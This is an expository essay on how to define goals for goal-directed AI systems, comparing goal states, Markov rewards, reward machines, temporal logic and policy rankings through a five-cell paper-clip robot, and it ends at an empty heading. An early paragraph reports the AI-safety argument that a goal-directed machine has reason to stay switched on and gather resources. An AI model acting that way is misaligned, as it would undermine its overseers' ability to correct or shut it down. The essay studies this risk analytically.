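# Defining goal-directed behaviour when goals are more than target states

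## What a goal state is and which goals it leaves out

Goal-directed behaviour is behaviour in pursuit of a goal, such as a chess program playing for checkmate or an animal walking to a water hole. Psychologists have long contrasted it with habit, which continues even after circumstances have changed. Researchers in artificial intelligence need the concept because they build machines by giving them goals, and many worry about machines that pursue the wrong ones.

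The simplest formal definition comes from automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions in advance. Under this definition, a goal is a set of states of the world, and a system pursues the goal when it acts to bring about one of them. This fits a delivery van heading for an address, but not such ordinary cases as a factory manager who wants as much output as possible or a nurse who has to keep a patient's temperature within bounds.

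The choice of definition matters most in arguments about the dangers of AI. Katja Grace (2021) describes an argument that advanced AI will tend to be goal-directed, meaning that it will consistently do whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. The worry is that a machine with almost any long-range goal has reason to stay switched on and gather resources, since both help it achieve that goal. In a comment on Adam Shimi's post *Focus* (2020), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah called goal-directedness a key driver of AI risk and said it still lacked a good definition. Shah's posts of 2018 and 2019 had relied on an intuitive sense of the term. He thought human well-being should count as a goal and "pick actions that start with the letter A" should not, but he had no theory of how to distinguish the two.

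If every possible behaviour counts as goal-directed, learning that a machine is goal-directed is no cause for alarm. But if only the pursuit of target states counts, the definition leaves out the paperclip maximizer, a standard thought experiment about a machine that turns everything within reach into paper clips, because that machine has no state at which it is finished.

### A robot on five cells

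Take a robot on a line of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. At each step it can move left, stay or move right, and a move into a wall leaves it in place. It makes one paper clip at each step it spends in cell 5.

A Markov decision process, or MDP, models a situation like this. It has a set of states (here the five cells), a set of actions (the three moves), transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state, and usually a reward. The transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards), treats this as a requirement on the state more than on the world. The state must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. The robot's cell meets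 this requirement because where the robot goes next depends on its present cell and its move, not on its earlier route.

A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in each situation. "Move right in every cell" is a stationary policy because the action depends only on the present state. With five cells and three actions, there are 3⁵ = 243 stationary policies without randomness. *A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets out the most general case, in which the action may also depend on the history, meaning what has happened in the run so far. The full sequence of states and actions in one run is called a trajectory.

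A Markov reward is a number for each step that depends only on that step's state, action and next state. For example, the robot could get 1 for every step it spends in cell 5 and 0 for every other step. Its return is the sum of these rewards over the run, with later rewards multiplied by powers of a discount factor below 1. Without discounting, a steady reward of 1 would add up to infinity in a task with no natural end, and *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines return as the discounted sum for such tasks.

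Suppose the robot starts in cell 3, goes straight to cell 5 and stays there, with a discount factor of 0.9. It spends step 0 in cell 3, step 1 in cell 4 and every step from step 2 onwards in cell 5. Its return is

0 + 0 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + … = 0.81 / (1 − 0.9) = 8.1.

A robot that starts in cell 5 and stays there has a return of 10, and each step of distance from the cell multiplies that return by 0.9. If the reward came with the move into cell 5 instead of with the step spent there, each reward would come one step earlier and the return would be 9.

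Where chance plays a part, the quantity of interest is the expected return, and reinforcement learning, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) puts it, is the search for a policy that maximises it. Say the robot's wheels slip one time in ten, so that "move right" from cell 3 leads to cell 4 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads nowhere. The same policy then has an expected return of about 7.9. (In Sutton and Barto's scheme the wheels belong to the environment and not to the agent, because the agent is only the part that chooses.)

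### The goal as a set of states

If the robot's goal is to be in cell 5, the goal is formally the set {5}, one of the 32 subsets of the five cells.

Planning research developed around goals of this kind. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) describes planning as finding a sequence of actions that brings about a desired goal state. Its example is Blocksworld, a classic exercise in which a program rearranges stacks of blocks on a table into a given final configuration. Such goals are appealing because one can check a plan by following it through and looking at the last state, and a search can stop as soon as it finds any path that works.

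In reinforcement learning, *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Goal-MDPs, in which the goal states can be absorbing, meaning that once the system reaches one, it stays there whatever it does, at no further cost. Other steps usually have a small cost. If each step has a cost of 1, the direct route has a total cost of 2 for the robot in cell 3, and the best policy is to take the shortest path.

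Early work on goal-directedness adopted the definition because it was similarly convenient. Shimi wanted to compare a system's behaviour with the behaviour that training towards a goal would produce (he called the resulting score "focus"), so he needed to turn goals into rewards. The conversion is mechanical for sets of states. *Focus* assigns a reward of 1 to states inside the set and 0 to all others. This goal differs slightly from that of the Goal-MDP because it concerns how much time the robot spends in the set and how soon, rather than arriving there.

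### Five goals that do not fit

Each pair of runs in the table starts in cell 3, lasts seven steps and ends in the same cell. A definition based only on the final state must therefore classify both runs in a pair the same way.

| Goal | A run that does well | A run that does badly |
|---|---|---|
| Make as many clips as possible | 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 5 |
| Stay between cells 2 and 4 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 3, 3 |
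| Never enter cell 1 | 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 3, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Touch cell 1 and then cell 5 | 3, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Keep output steady, at one clip every second step | 3, 4, 5, 4, 5, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5, 5, 4, 4, 5 |

In the clip example, the good run makes five clips and the bad run makes one, but both reach cell 5. Adding the number of clips to the state doesn't help. If the goal is the set of states with at least a hundred clips, the robot is done at a hundred, and any other threshold has the same problem. Shimi's reward works better, but only because time spent in cell 5 happens to equal the number of clips made in this example. If a slower machine in cell 3 made half a clip per step, no choice of set would give the right ranking. With {5}, time at the slow machine would count for nothing, and with {3, 5} it would count as much as time at the fast one.

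Staying between cells 2 and 4 and never entering cell 1 are both goals about every step of the run. The robot in cell 3 has reached the set {2, 3, 4} before it does anything, so aiming to reach the set gives it no guidance. Planners handle such goals with constraints on the whole sequence of states. In the notation that Mantenoglou and colleagues use, Always(φ) means that the condition φ holds in every state of the sequence, so a single lapse makes the goal fail, whatever happens later. With a reward for time spent in the set, a lapse only lowers the score. If the robot makes the brief excursion to cell 5 shown in the table and then stays in cell 3 for ever, it scores 9.19 out of 10 despite having failed the task.

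A robot that must visit cell 1 before settling in cell 5 needs memory. In cell 3 it should go left if it has not yet touched cell 1 and right if it has, and no deterministic stationary policy can do both. Rewarding the robot for being in either cell makes the problem worse, because the robot then earns more by ignoring the order. With {1, 5} as the set of goal states, it earns about 6.1 if it visits cell 1 and then settles in cell 5, but 8.1 if it goes to the nearer of the two and stays there.

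The English phrase "touch cell 1 and then cell 5" is also ambiguous. The constraint SometimeBefore(cell 5, cell 1) requires a visit to cell 1 at some point before every visit to cell 5. SometimeAfter(cell 1, cell 5) requires that the robot get to cell 5 after every visit to cell 1. A robot that goes to cell 5, back to cell 1 and then to cell 5 again satisfies the second constraint but not the first. A robot that never leaves cell 3 satisfies both, so one has to add a requirement that the visits take place.

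Steady output may be the most awkward case. The two runs in the last row spend the same number of steps in each cell and make three clips each, differing only in how the clips are spaced. With discounting, the reward for time in cell 5 is even slightly higher for the uneven run, because it makes its second clip one step earlier.

A defender of goal states can answer much of this by putting more information into the state. If the robot carries a mark that records whether it has been in cell 1, there are ten states instead of five, "in cell 5 with the mark set" is an ordinary goal state, and a stationary policy can reach it. Mantenoglou and colleagues do this systematically. Their compilers take a planning problem with constraints and add "monitoring atoms", facts that track the status of each constraint, so that an ordinary planner can solve the result. An Always constraint does not even need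 a mark. For example, forbidding the move left from cell 2 is enough to keep the robot out of cell 1. For steady production, the state could include a record of the previous step's output.

The reply works well for goals that a run either meets or fails, but less well for "as many as possible". *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* credits Dimitri Bertsekas with a result that seems to cover this case too: MDPs can be transformed into equivalent Goal-MDPs. In the standard construction for the clip robot, every step has a 0.1 probability of ending the run by a jump to an extra absorbing state, which is the goal, and each step outside cell 5 carries a penalty of 1. The robot that goes straight from cell 3 to cell 5 then has an average total penalty of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, which is 10 minus its old return of 8.1, so the policy with the lowest average penalty is also the one with the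 highest return. But the robot eventually reaches this goal state whatever it does, so the preference for clips is now expressed by the penalties and not by the goal state.

Other researchers keep the state unchanged and write the goal as a formula about the trajectory. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), a basic goal requires a state-action pair from a given set to occur now, at the next step or eventually. Basic goals can be combined into sequences, and sequences can be joined by "or". A goal's depth is the length of its longest sequence. Reaching a target state is a goal of depth 1, and "eventually cell 1, then eventually cell 5" is a goal of depth 2. The language has no operator for "always", so it still cannot express the goal of the robot that must stay between cells 2 and 4 for ever.

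### Five tests for a definition

Much of the thinking about what a better definition should achieve comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways to predict what a system will do. We take the physical stance when we work out the physics of the robot's battery, motor currents and wheel friction. We take the design stance when we rely on what the parts are for, such as a sensor that reads the cell number and a program that sends "right" whenever the number is below 5. We take the intentional stance when we credit the system with beliefs and desires and predict that it will do what makes sense given them. If the robot wants clips and believes it can make them in cell 5, we predict that it will go there. Dennett justifies the intentional stance by how well it predicts, and he is content to apply it to a thermostat. He does not say what may count as a goal, or how much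 better the predictions must be.

In a January 2021 post, Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman reviewed the literature on goal-directedness and drew five tests from it. They wanted a benchmark for proposed definitions, and did not endorse every intuition behind the tests. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* later treated the same five as properties of systems whose behaviour is goal-directed, whatever their internal workings.

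A definition must restrict the space of goals. It cannot admit every utility function (an assignment of numbers to outcomes that represents preferences among them), because any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Defining goals as sets of states restricts them fairly well. Under Shimi's reward, only two of the robot's 32 sets, the empty set and the set of all five cells, make every policy optimal. The difficulty is to admit the goals in the table without admitting every other goal too.

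The test of explanation turns Dennett's idea into a requirement. A definition should supply a way of explaining systems by their goals, and the more goal-directed a system is, the better these explanations should predict its behaviour compared with mechanical ones. How well an explanation predicts behaviour may depend on who is predicting and what information they have. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) still asks "What exactly is a goal?" and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively.

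Generalization concerns what happens when the environment changes. Suppose we move the clip machine to cell 1. A robot pursuing clips will turn round once it learns of the move, whereas a robot with the fixed rule "move right" will keep pressing against the right-hand wall. In the original environment, nobody could have told the two apart. A more goal-directed system should adapt more in this way. The reviewers found no one who disputed this, at least for systems with some competence.

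Far-sightedness is a less widely shared requirement. Writers on AI safety expect a more goal-directed system to take account of more distant consequences, because the dangers that concern them come from long-range plans. Dennett doesn't require this, and neither do the neuroscientists who study goals and habits. The discount factor makes the idea precise. With the slow machine back in cell 3 and the fast one in cell 5, a robot that starts in cell 3 does best to stay there if its discount factor is below one half, and to move to cell 5 if the factor is above one half. The robot with the lower factor may be no less directed at clips, just more impatient.

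The reviewers distinguish how far a system can get with its goal from how efficiently it proceeds. Only a minimum of the first should matter for goal-directedness. A robot whose wheels jam in cell 4 makes no clips, but it is still pursuing them if it keeps trying to move right. It becomes doubtful whether the robot is trying at all only when its performance is bad enough. Efficiency, however, should rise with goal-directedness. A robot that wastes one step on the way from cell 3 earns 7.29 instead of 8.1, and the delay is some evidence that it is pursuing the goal less strongly. The reviewers have doubts about this criterion too, because Jessica Taylor's quantilizers, AI designs that pick at random from the best few per cent of actions rather than taking the best one, deliberately give up efficiency to avoid the side effects of extreme optimization and may well still achieve the goal.

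## Choose what the goal ranks: states, trajectories or policies

A set of goal states only divides states into wanted and unwanted ones. A more general definition can score single steps, evaluate whole trajectories or compare policies directly. Each of these can express goals that the simpler ones can't, but the richer definitions usually make it harder to work out what the agent should do.

### The form of a goal and its meaning

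To compare such choices, Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, borrow the distinction between form and meaning from linguistics. Someone who resolves to eat out less and someone who resolves to cook at home more express nearly the same goal in different forms. Abel and Ho treat a reward function as the form of a goal, and the preferences over policies that follow from it as the meaning. A reward of 7 therefore has meaning only through its effect on how policies are ranked.

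Suppose one robot earns 1 for each step in cell 5, while another earns 5 for each step there and 3 for each step elsewhere. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second robot's return is always 30 more than twice the first's, so the two have the same goal.

Small changes to a reward can also change which policy ranks highest. Designers often add bonuses for progress because a distant reward is hard to learn from. If the robot gets a bonus of 2 for each move to the right, on top of its reward for time in cell 5, going from cell 3 to cell 5 and staying there has a return of 11.9. Shuttling for ever between cells 4 and 5 has a return of 15.7, even though it halves the output of clips. Abel and Ho cite a 1999 result by Andrew Ng and colleagues on how to avoid this. The designer gives each cell a "potential", such as its number, and at each step adds 0.9 times the potential of the next cell minus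 the potential of the present one. Over a whole run these extras cancel, except for a loss of 3 that comes from starting in cell 3. This loss is the same for every policy, so the ranking doesn't change.

The form of a goal also matters when combining goals. The best way to touch cell 1 is to go left and the best way to touch cell 5 is to go right, but averaging the two moves leaves the robot in cell 3. One has to combine the goals first and then plan for the combined goal. Abel and Ho make the same point using a rat and three pieces of cheese, and conclude that a theory of goals needs both rules for combining goals and an account of what the combined goals mean.

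### Sets of states and Markov rewards

The goal {5} is ambiguous as a ranking of policies. If the robot only has to reach cell 5, a robot that arrives at step 2 and then returns to cell 3 permanently is as successful as one that stays. Shimi's reward is instead for time spent in cell 5, so the robot that leaves scores 0.81 and the one that stays scores 8.1. To keep the original meaning, the run must end on arrival, and both robots then score 0.81. Discounting still favours speed, so a robot that arrives one step later scores 0.73.

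A goal in the form of a Markov reward consists of a reward function and a discount factor, and it ranks policies by expected return. Such a goal can account for the slow machine in cell 3, which no set of states could do. The designer sets the reward in cell 3 to 0.5, the number of clips the machine makes per step. Staying there then has a return of 5 and moving to cell 5 has a return of 8.6, so the goal correctly ranks moving above staying. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximizing the expected sum of such a reward signal.

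Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, set out to examine this hypothesis and found that they first had to define a task. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learner, Bob, through rewards alone. If the task is just one policy for Bob to follow, Alice can always succeed, at least when the policy is deterministic and stationary, as Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out. She can give Bob 1 whenever he does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. (The same trick makes a goal out of any behaviour whatever, which is a danger in every rich goal language.)

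But naming the best policy leaves out how the others compare. In a grid with a goal square and a fire, walking into the fire and idling at the start are both failures, though Alice surely prefers idling. Abel and colleagues therefore consider three richer kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, and a partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. Skalse and Abate ask for a complete ordering of the policies. Learning algorithms seldom find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward has to correctly rank the imperfect ones they do find. This standard is demanding, since a designer may not care how a reward ranks two hopeless policies. Markov rewards can also fail to express a set of acceptable policies, which is a weaker requirement.

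### A task that no Markov reward expresses

Suppose the robot starts in cell 4 and a conveyor carries it back and forth between cells 4 and 5, whatever the robot does. At each step, the robot chooses only whether to show a red or a green light. It has four deterministic stationary policies, RR, RG, GR and GG, where the first letter is the colour in cell 4 and the second is the colour in cell 5. We want different colours in the two cells, so only RG and GR are acceptable.

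Let a(c) be the reward for showing colour c in cell 4, b(d) the reward for showing colour d in cell 5, and γ the discount factor. The robot is in cell 4 at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and in cell 5 at the steps between. The return of the policy cd is therefore

V(cd) = [a(c) + γ b(d)] / (1 − γ²).

Adding up the two acceptable policies gives

V(RG) + V(GR) = [a(R) + a(G) + γ b(R) + γ b(G)] / (1 − γ²) = V(RR) + V(GG).

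If both acceptable policies had higher returns than both unacceptable ones, the sum on the left would be larger than the sum on the right. The sums are equal, so no reward can rank the policies this way. For example, with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 for red in cell 4 and for green in cell 5 gives RG a return of 10, but GR gets 0, which is less than RR (5.3) and GG (4.7).

Abel and colleagues use a two-state case of this kind to prove that each of their three kinds of task has instances that no Markov reward can express. They argue from optimal actions. If red in cell 4 is optimal together with green in cell 5, it is also optimal together with red in cell 5, because a Markov reward cannot make the worth of one choice depend on the other. The argument from sums also shows that no Markov reward can meet a looser demand, which lets the acceptable policies have different returns as long as both returns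 are higher than those of all other policies. Changing the discount factor or the transition probabilities does not help either.

Some tasks fail because they distinguish between policies that differ only in states the robot never visits. In one such task, "move right in every cell" is the only acceptable policy for the ordinary robot that starts in cell 3. Eight other policies differ from it only in cells 1 and 2, which the robot never visits, so they have the same return as it under every reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), in which Michael Bowling and colleagues give axioms for when a Markov reward suffices, discusses a similar counterexample and traces it to a state that neither policy reaches.

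Abel and colleagues found the same limit beyond the coloured lights example, which may look contrived. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express only some of these sets, and the share they could express fell as the policies within a set became less alike.

Using several rewards at once avoids the limit. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), Shuwa Miura proved that for any given set of deterministic policies, some multidimensional Markov reward picks out that set, if a policy counts as acceptable when its return is high enough in every dimension. For the lights, one reward can count red steps and the other green steps, with a return of at least 4 required from each. RG passes with 5.3 for red and 4.7 for green, and GR passes with the reverse.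 RR and GG fail because each gets 0 for one of the colours.

### Adding memory

A single Markov reward can also work for the lights if the state includes the colour the robot showed last. The designer then gives 1 for each change of colour, so RG and GR both earn 9 while RR and GG earn nothing. The theorem therefore holds only relative to a choice of states. Abel and colleagues accept this. They take the states as given and note that a reward based on history raises the question of whether the state space must change too.

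Memory also helps the robot that must touch cell 1 and then cell 5. No deterministic stationary policy can complete this task from cell 3, but a random policy eventually can. If the robot chooses left or right by coin toss in the middle cells and turns round at the walls, it takes 28 steps on average, compared with 6 for a robot with memory.

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen et al., 2020) gives a standard way to supply the memory. A reward machine is a small state machine that runs alongside the environment. It has a start state, a rule for moving between states when certain events occur, and a reward function for each state. It may also have terminal states, which end the task. In the paper's main example, a robot must fetch coffee and deliver it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine has one state for before the robot picks up the coffee and another for after,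 and it gives a reward of 1 only for a delivery made in the second state.

For the five-cell robot, the machine starts in the state "not yet" and moves to "touched" when the robot enters cell 1. When the robot enters cell 5 in the state "touched", the machine gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. The reward depends on history if the state is only the cell, but it is Markov for pairs of a cell and a machine state. These ten pairs are the same states as for the robot that carries a mark for cell 1. Moving left in "not yet" and right in "touched" finishes the task in six steps, with a return of 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that any policy has the same expected return in this enlarged MDP as in the original environment with the machine attached.

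*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the machine's role as keeping just enough memory to make the reward Markov again, so that ordinary learning algorithms work. An ordinary reward machine outputs fixed numbers, so it cannot represent a noisy reward, such as the price of ore whose purity varies. The paper therefore replaces the numbers with probability distributions. The noise does not affect a ranking by expected return, which depends only on each distribution's average.

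The machine's finite memory imposes a harder limit. The machine can count to a hundred clips with 101 states, but it cannot check whether the robot has spent the same number of steps in cell 1 as in cell 5, because the difference between the two counts can grow without bound.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for writing conditions on whole trajectories. It combines statements about single steps using "and", "or", "not" and the operators next, always, eventually and until. The robot's task becomes Eventually(cell 1 and Eventually(cell 5)). Always(cell 2 or cell 3 or cell 4) keeps the robot within bounds, and Always(Eventually(cell 5)) requires it to keep returning to cell 5 forever. A formula is either true or false of a trajectory, and LTL ranks policies by the probability that the formula is true.

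*DeepDFA* (2026) uses a version of temporal logic for finite runs, in which a formula corresponds to an automaton that one can pair with the environment just like a reward machine. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) prove in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* that temporal logic and reward machines are not interchangeable for infinite runs.

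A run either satisfies an LTL formula or does not. In an environment without chance, every deterministic policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 or 0, so LTL cannot put three such policies in strict order. For example, it cannot rank going straight to cell 5 first, dawdling on the way second and never going third.

Conversely, LTL can rank policies in a way that discounted rewards cannot. Suppose the goal is never to leave cell 3. A robot that leaves with a probability of one in a thousand at each step will eventually leave, so it satisfies the formula with probability 0, the same as a robot that leaves at once. With a reward machine that gives 1 for each step until the robot leaves, its expected return is 9.91, and that of a robot that never leaves is 10. No adjustment of the rewards can produce the LTL ranking, because expected discounted return changes smoothly with the policy.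 If all policies with some chance of leaving at each step tie, however small that chance, then the policy that never leaves must tie with them.

### How much of the history to keep

Instead of adding one bit to the state to accommodate one goal, one could make the entire history the state. Any goal that a finished run either meets or fails would then be a set of goal states. But the robot has about 3.5 billion possible histories after 20 steps, and it would never be in the same state twice, so nothing it learned in one state would apply directly to another. Abel and colleagues give this growth in the number of histories as one of their reasons for studying Markov rewards.

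Keeping the full record also loses structure. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) criticizes an earlier design in which both the conditions for moving between machine states and the rewards can depend on the whole trajectory so far. Functions that powerful make the machine redundant. A reader can see from the "touched" bit what matters about the past, but would have to work it out from the full record.

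Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024) derive states from the goal in *States as goal-directed concepts*. They define a goal as a preference relation over probability distributions of experience, where an experience is a finite sequence of observations and actions. Distributions that the goal ranks as equally good together form one "telic state". In an earlier version of the paper, Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023) contrast this with the usual approach, which takes the states as given and picks some of them as goals.

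If the robot's goal is only to have made more clips, all runs with the same number of clips belong together, whatever route they took. To move towards a group, the agent adjusts its policy to reduce the "telic distance", which is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between any distribution in the group and the one the policy produces. The chance that a sample from the policy looks typical of the group shrinks as the sample grows, and it shrinks faster when the telic distance is larger.

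Telic states group outcomes that are equally good, but knowing the telic state is not always enough to choose the next action. For example, a goal might sort individual runs into only two groups: those that have touched cell 1 and then cell 5, and those that have not. A robot that knows only that its run is in the unfinished group cannot tell whether to go left or right in cell 3. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that the grouping discards information and need not be Markov.

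They also applied the idea to rats that chose between two wells of sugar water, scoring each rat's history by the amount of liquid, the delay and the side chosen. They then picked the weights on these three features that made the rat's own behaviour score highest. The weights on larger amounts and shorter delays were greater than for simulated rats that chose at random, but in the 2023 analysis the weight on the side chosen was not greater. The comparison with random choice is needed because the method finds a best-fitting goal for any animal.

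### Scoring whole trajectories

A function of trajectories gives a number to each complete run and ranks policies by the expected value of that number. For steady output, it could subtract a point whenever the robot makes clips on both of two successive steps or on neither. It can express any goal that LTL or a reward machine can, and also the comparison of time in cells 1 and 5 that a finite memory could not make.

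People need to be able to read such functions to use them. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, write goals as short programs that take a record of states and actions and return a score. They wanted to capture goals like that of Gareth Wild, who set out to park in every space of a supermarket car park. They asked people to invent single-player games in a simulated child's bedroom, collected 98, and translated each by hand into a language with terms for relations between objects and for timing, such as "then" and "until". A program for a throwing game might give a point each time the player holds a ball, then lets go of it, and the ball stays in motion until it lands in a bin.

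The games share a good deal of structure. Five patterns made up 47.5 per cent of all occurrences, while half of the 126 distinct patterns occurred only once. Davidson and colleagues also built a program that generates new games. Human judges rated the generated games about the same as participants' games when they were of a type that participants had also invented. They rated the other generated games lower on several measures, including how human-like they were. This is good evidence that ordinary goals go beyond target states. It is weaker evidence that programs can capture goals in general, because the researchers had asked for games with a score and expected to lose something when translating them into programs.

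Trajectory functions can also express caution. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble has the higher expected return, 5.5, but if we score each run by the square root of its return, the safe policy averages 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can have the same effect. When the discount factor is at least one half, any two Markov rewards that rank all trajectories alike have returns that differ only by a positive factor and an added constant. Neither the square root nor any other standard formula for risk aversion changes returns in this way. A cautious owner values the hundredth clip less than the first, but a Markov reward for a clip does not depend on what happened before.

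The theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including those that a given environment rules out. In an environment that branches like a tree and never returns to an earlier state, a designer could assign any score to the end points. This requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and the resulting reward would be wrong in a different one. Skalse and Abate therefore consider the general case more relevant. They are not sure that the condition on the discount factor is necessary.

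A trajectory function cannot represent every attitude to risk. Suppose the owner will tolerate a 1 per cent chance that the robot enters cell 1, and is indifferent to any further reduction. In the simplest case there are only two possible runs, one that enters cell 1 and one that avoids it. If p is the probability of entering, the expected score is p times the score of the first run plus (1 − p) times the score of the second. This is linear in p, so if it is constant from 0 to 1 per cent, it is constant everywhere and the limit has no effect. The owner's limit applies to a probability, which is a property of the policy rather than of any single run.

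### Scoring where a policy spends its time

The occupancy measure of a policy records the expected discounted time spent on each transition, meaning each combination of a state, an action and a next state. If we count only cells, the robot that goes straight from cell 3 to cell 5 has an occupancy of 1 for cell 3, 0.9 for cell 4 and 8.1 for cell 5. A Markov reward multiplies each entry by a fixed number and adds the results. A function of occupancy measures can combine the entries in any way, including with a cut-off at a given level.

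Ranking policies is useful when an agent has several objectives. If a machine that makes pins is added in cell 1, the owner could judge a policy by the smaller of its expected returns for pins and for clips. Skalse and Abate examine this rule and three others: ranking by a first objective and using a second only to break ties, counting how many objectives reach a threshold, and maximizing one objective subject to a minimum on another. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a rule's ranking only if the rule is equivalent to ranking policies by a weighted sum of the separate rewards, and that none of the four is, except in degenerate cases. The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem in 1955 about combining individuals' preferences into a group's.

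No finite weight can express strict priority if policies can act at random. Suppose the owner wants the robot to spend as little time as possible in cell 1, and cares about clips only to decide between policies that are equal in this respect. The designer might subtract 1,000 for each step in cell 1. But a policy that increases the expected time in cell 1 by 0.0001 and the expected output by one clip would then score higher, and the same happens with any finite weight if the increase in time is small enough. If the robot could use only the 243 deterministic policies, the differences in time could not be arbitrarily small, and a large enough weight would work.

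Subramani and colleagues show that, for stationary policies, the occupancy measure determines the probability of every possible trajectory, so a goal that depends on it can depend on everything the policy might do. This no longer holds when policies can use their history. Suppose the robot on the conveyor tosses a coin once, at the start, to choose a colour that it then shows for ever, while another robot tosses a coin at every step. Both spend the same expected time on each colour in each cell. A reward machine that gives 1 for each change of colour distinguishes them, with a return of 0 for the first robot and 4.5 for the second. Since agents with memory are common, this is a serious reservation about basing a general definition on occupancy measures.

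### Ranking policies directly

The most general option is to rank the policies themselves. Such a ranking can distinguish "move right in every cell" from the eight policies that differ from it only in cells the robot never visits. The difference may matter to an owner who cares what the robot would do if somebody put it down in cell 1. But the owner can express that preference more simply by giving the robot a small chance of starting in each cell.

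A bare ordering can also be very long to write down. The 243 deterministic policies alone can be strictly ranked in more than 10⁴⁷⁵ ways, and most of these rankings can't be described more briefly than by listing the policies in order. Assigning a number to each policy is more compact but slightly less general, because once random policies are included, real numbers can't represent some rankings with strict priorities.

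Even a complete ranking of policies applies to only one environment, which matters for what Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, such as the instruction to always be able to return to the start state. The robot must keep that option open but need not use it. Suppose a ledge between cells 4 and 5 lets the robot drop into cell 5 but not climb out. A penalty for being in cell 5 then expresses the instruction. If the ledge is between cells 3 and 2 instead, with the drop on the left, the penalty must apply to cells 1 and 2. Skalse and Abate define a modal reward as one that depends on the transition probabilities as well as on the state and action. They prove that an ordinary reward can match it in any single environment, but that no single ordinary reward can match it in all of them unless the dependence on transition probabilities makes no real difference to the rankings.

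Skalse and Abate consider this a limit and not just an inconvenience. A designer who knows the environment can work out which states to penalize, but they argue that the point of reinforcement learning is to specify tasks for environments that nobody has mapped. They also expect modal instructions to hold up better under change. If its simulator was slightly wrong, a robot that avoids states from which it could quickly get into trouble still has some margin, unlike a robot that only avoids trouble itself.

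### Seventeen languages compared

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 goal languages in environments with finitely many states and actions, using stationary policies that may choose actions at random. One language is at least as expressive as another if, in every such environment, it can produce every ordering of policies that the other can. They determined whether this relation holds for all 289 ordered pairs, including each language paired with itself.

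Direct orderings of policies are at the top. Just below are orderings of occupancy measures and functions that assign a number to each policy, neither of which covers the other. Functions of occupancy measures come next, followed by functions of trajectories, which in turn cover reward machines and LTL. Markov rewards are near the bottom. Five of the languages can each express an ordering that none of the other four can:

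| Goal language | How it scores a policy | A goal that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | Expected discounted sum of rewards that depend on a finite memory | Change the colour of the light as often as possible |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a formula is true of the run | Never leave cell 3 |
| Limit average reward | Average reward per step in the long run | Reach the highest rate of output, however late |
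| Regularized reinforcement learning | Expected return minus a penalty based on the policy's action probabilities | Make clips with moves that are hard to predict |
| Outer nonlinear Markov reward | A function applied to the expected return | Get an expected return of at least 5, with no credit for more |

Regularized reinforcement learning can rank tossing a coin between left and right above making either move for certain. No function that scores trajectories can produce this ranking in a single choice between two runs, because the coin toss's expected score is the average of the two runs' scores, which cannot exceed the higher one.

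A language higher in the ordering is not necessarily a better choice. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the languages at the top is tractable to optimize in general, although they did not study tractability. Some of their equivalences also depend on unrealistic resources. To match every function of occupancy measures with a combination of separate rewards, their construction uses one reward per transition, which makes 5 × 3 × 5 = 75 rewards for the robot. Another proof uses a reward that gives every trajectory a different return, so the return encodes the whole trajectory, but a computer that stores numbers with finite precision could not decode it.

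Markov rewards are popular in large part because they allow dynamic programming, which computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. Abel and Ho list several languages that go beyond Markov rewards and still allow it, including average reward and some forms of risk sensitivity, but they list strict priorities as a case that does not. Skalse and Abate cite other algorithms for strict priorities and for constraints, and suggest that an agent could improve any smoothly varying combination of objectives in small steps.

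The robot's goals need few of these tools. A Markov reward is enough for making as many clips as possible. Visiting two cells in order or alternating output also requires one bit of memory. An Always formula can express staying within bounds or keeping out of cell 1. A reward machine that ends the run at the first lapse also works if it is acceptable to rank a later lapse above an earlier one. The owner who tolerates a 1 per cent risk needs a rule that applies to the policy's probabilities, and a constraint on the expected outcome is enough.

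## Check whether a reward can express the preferences

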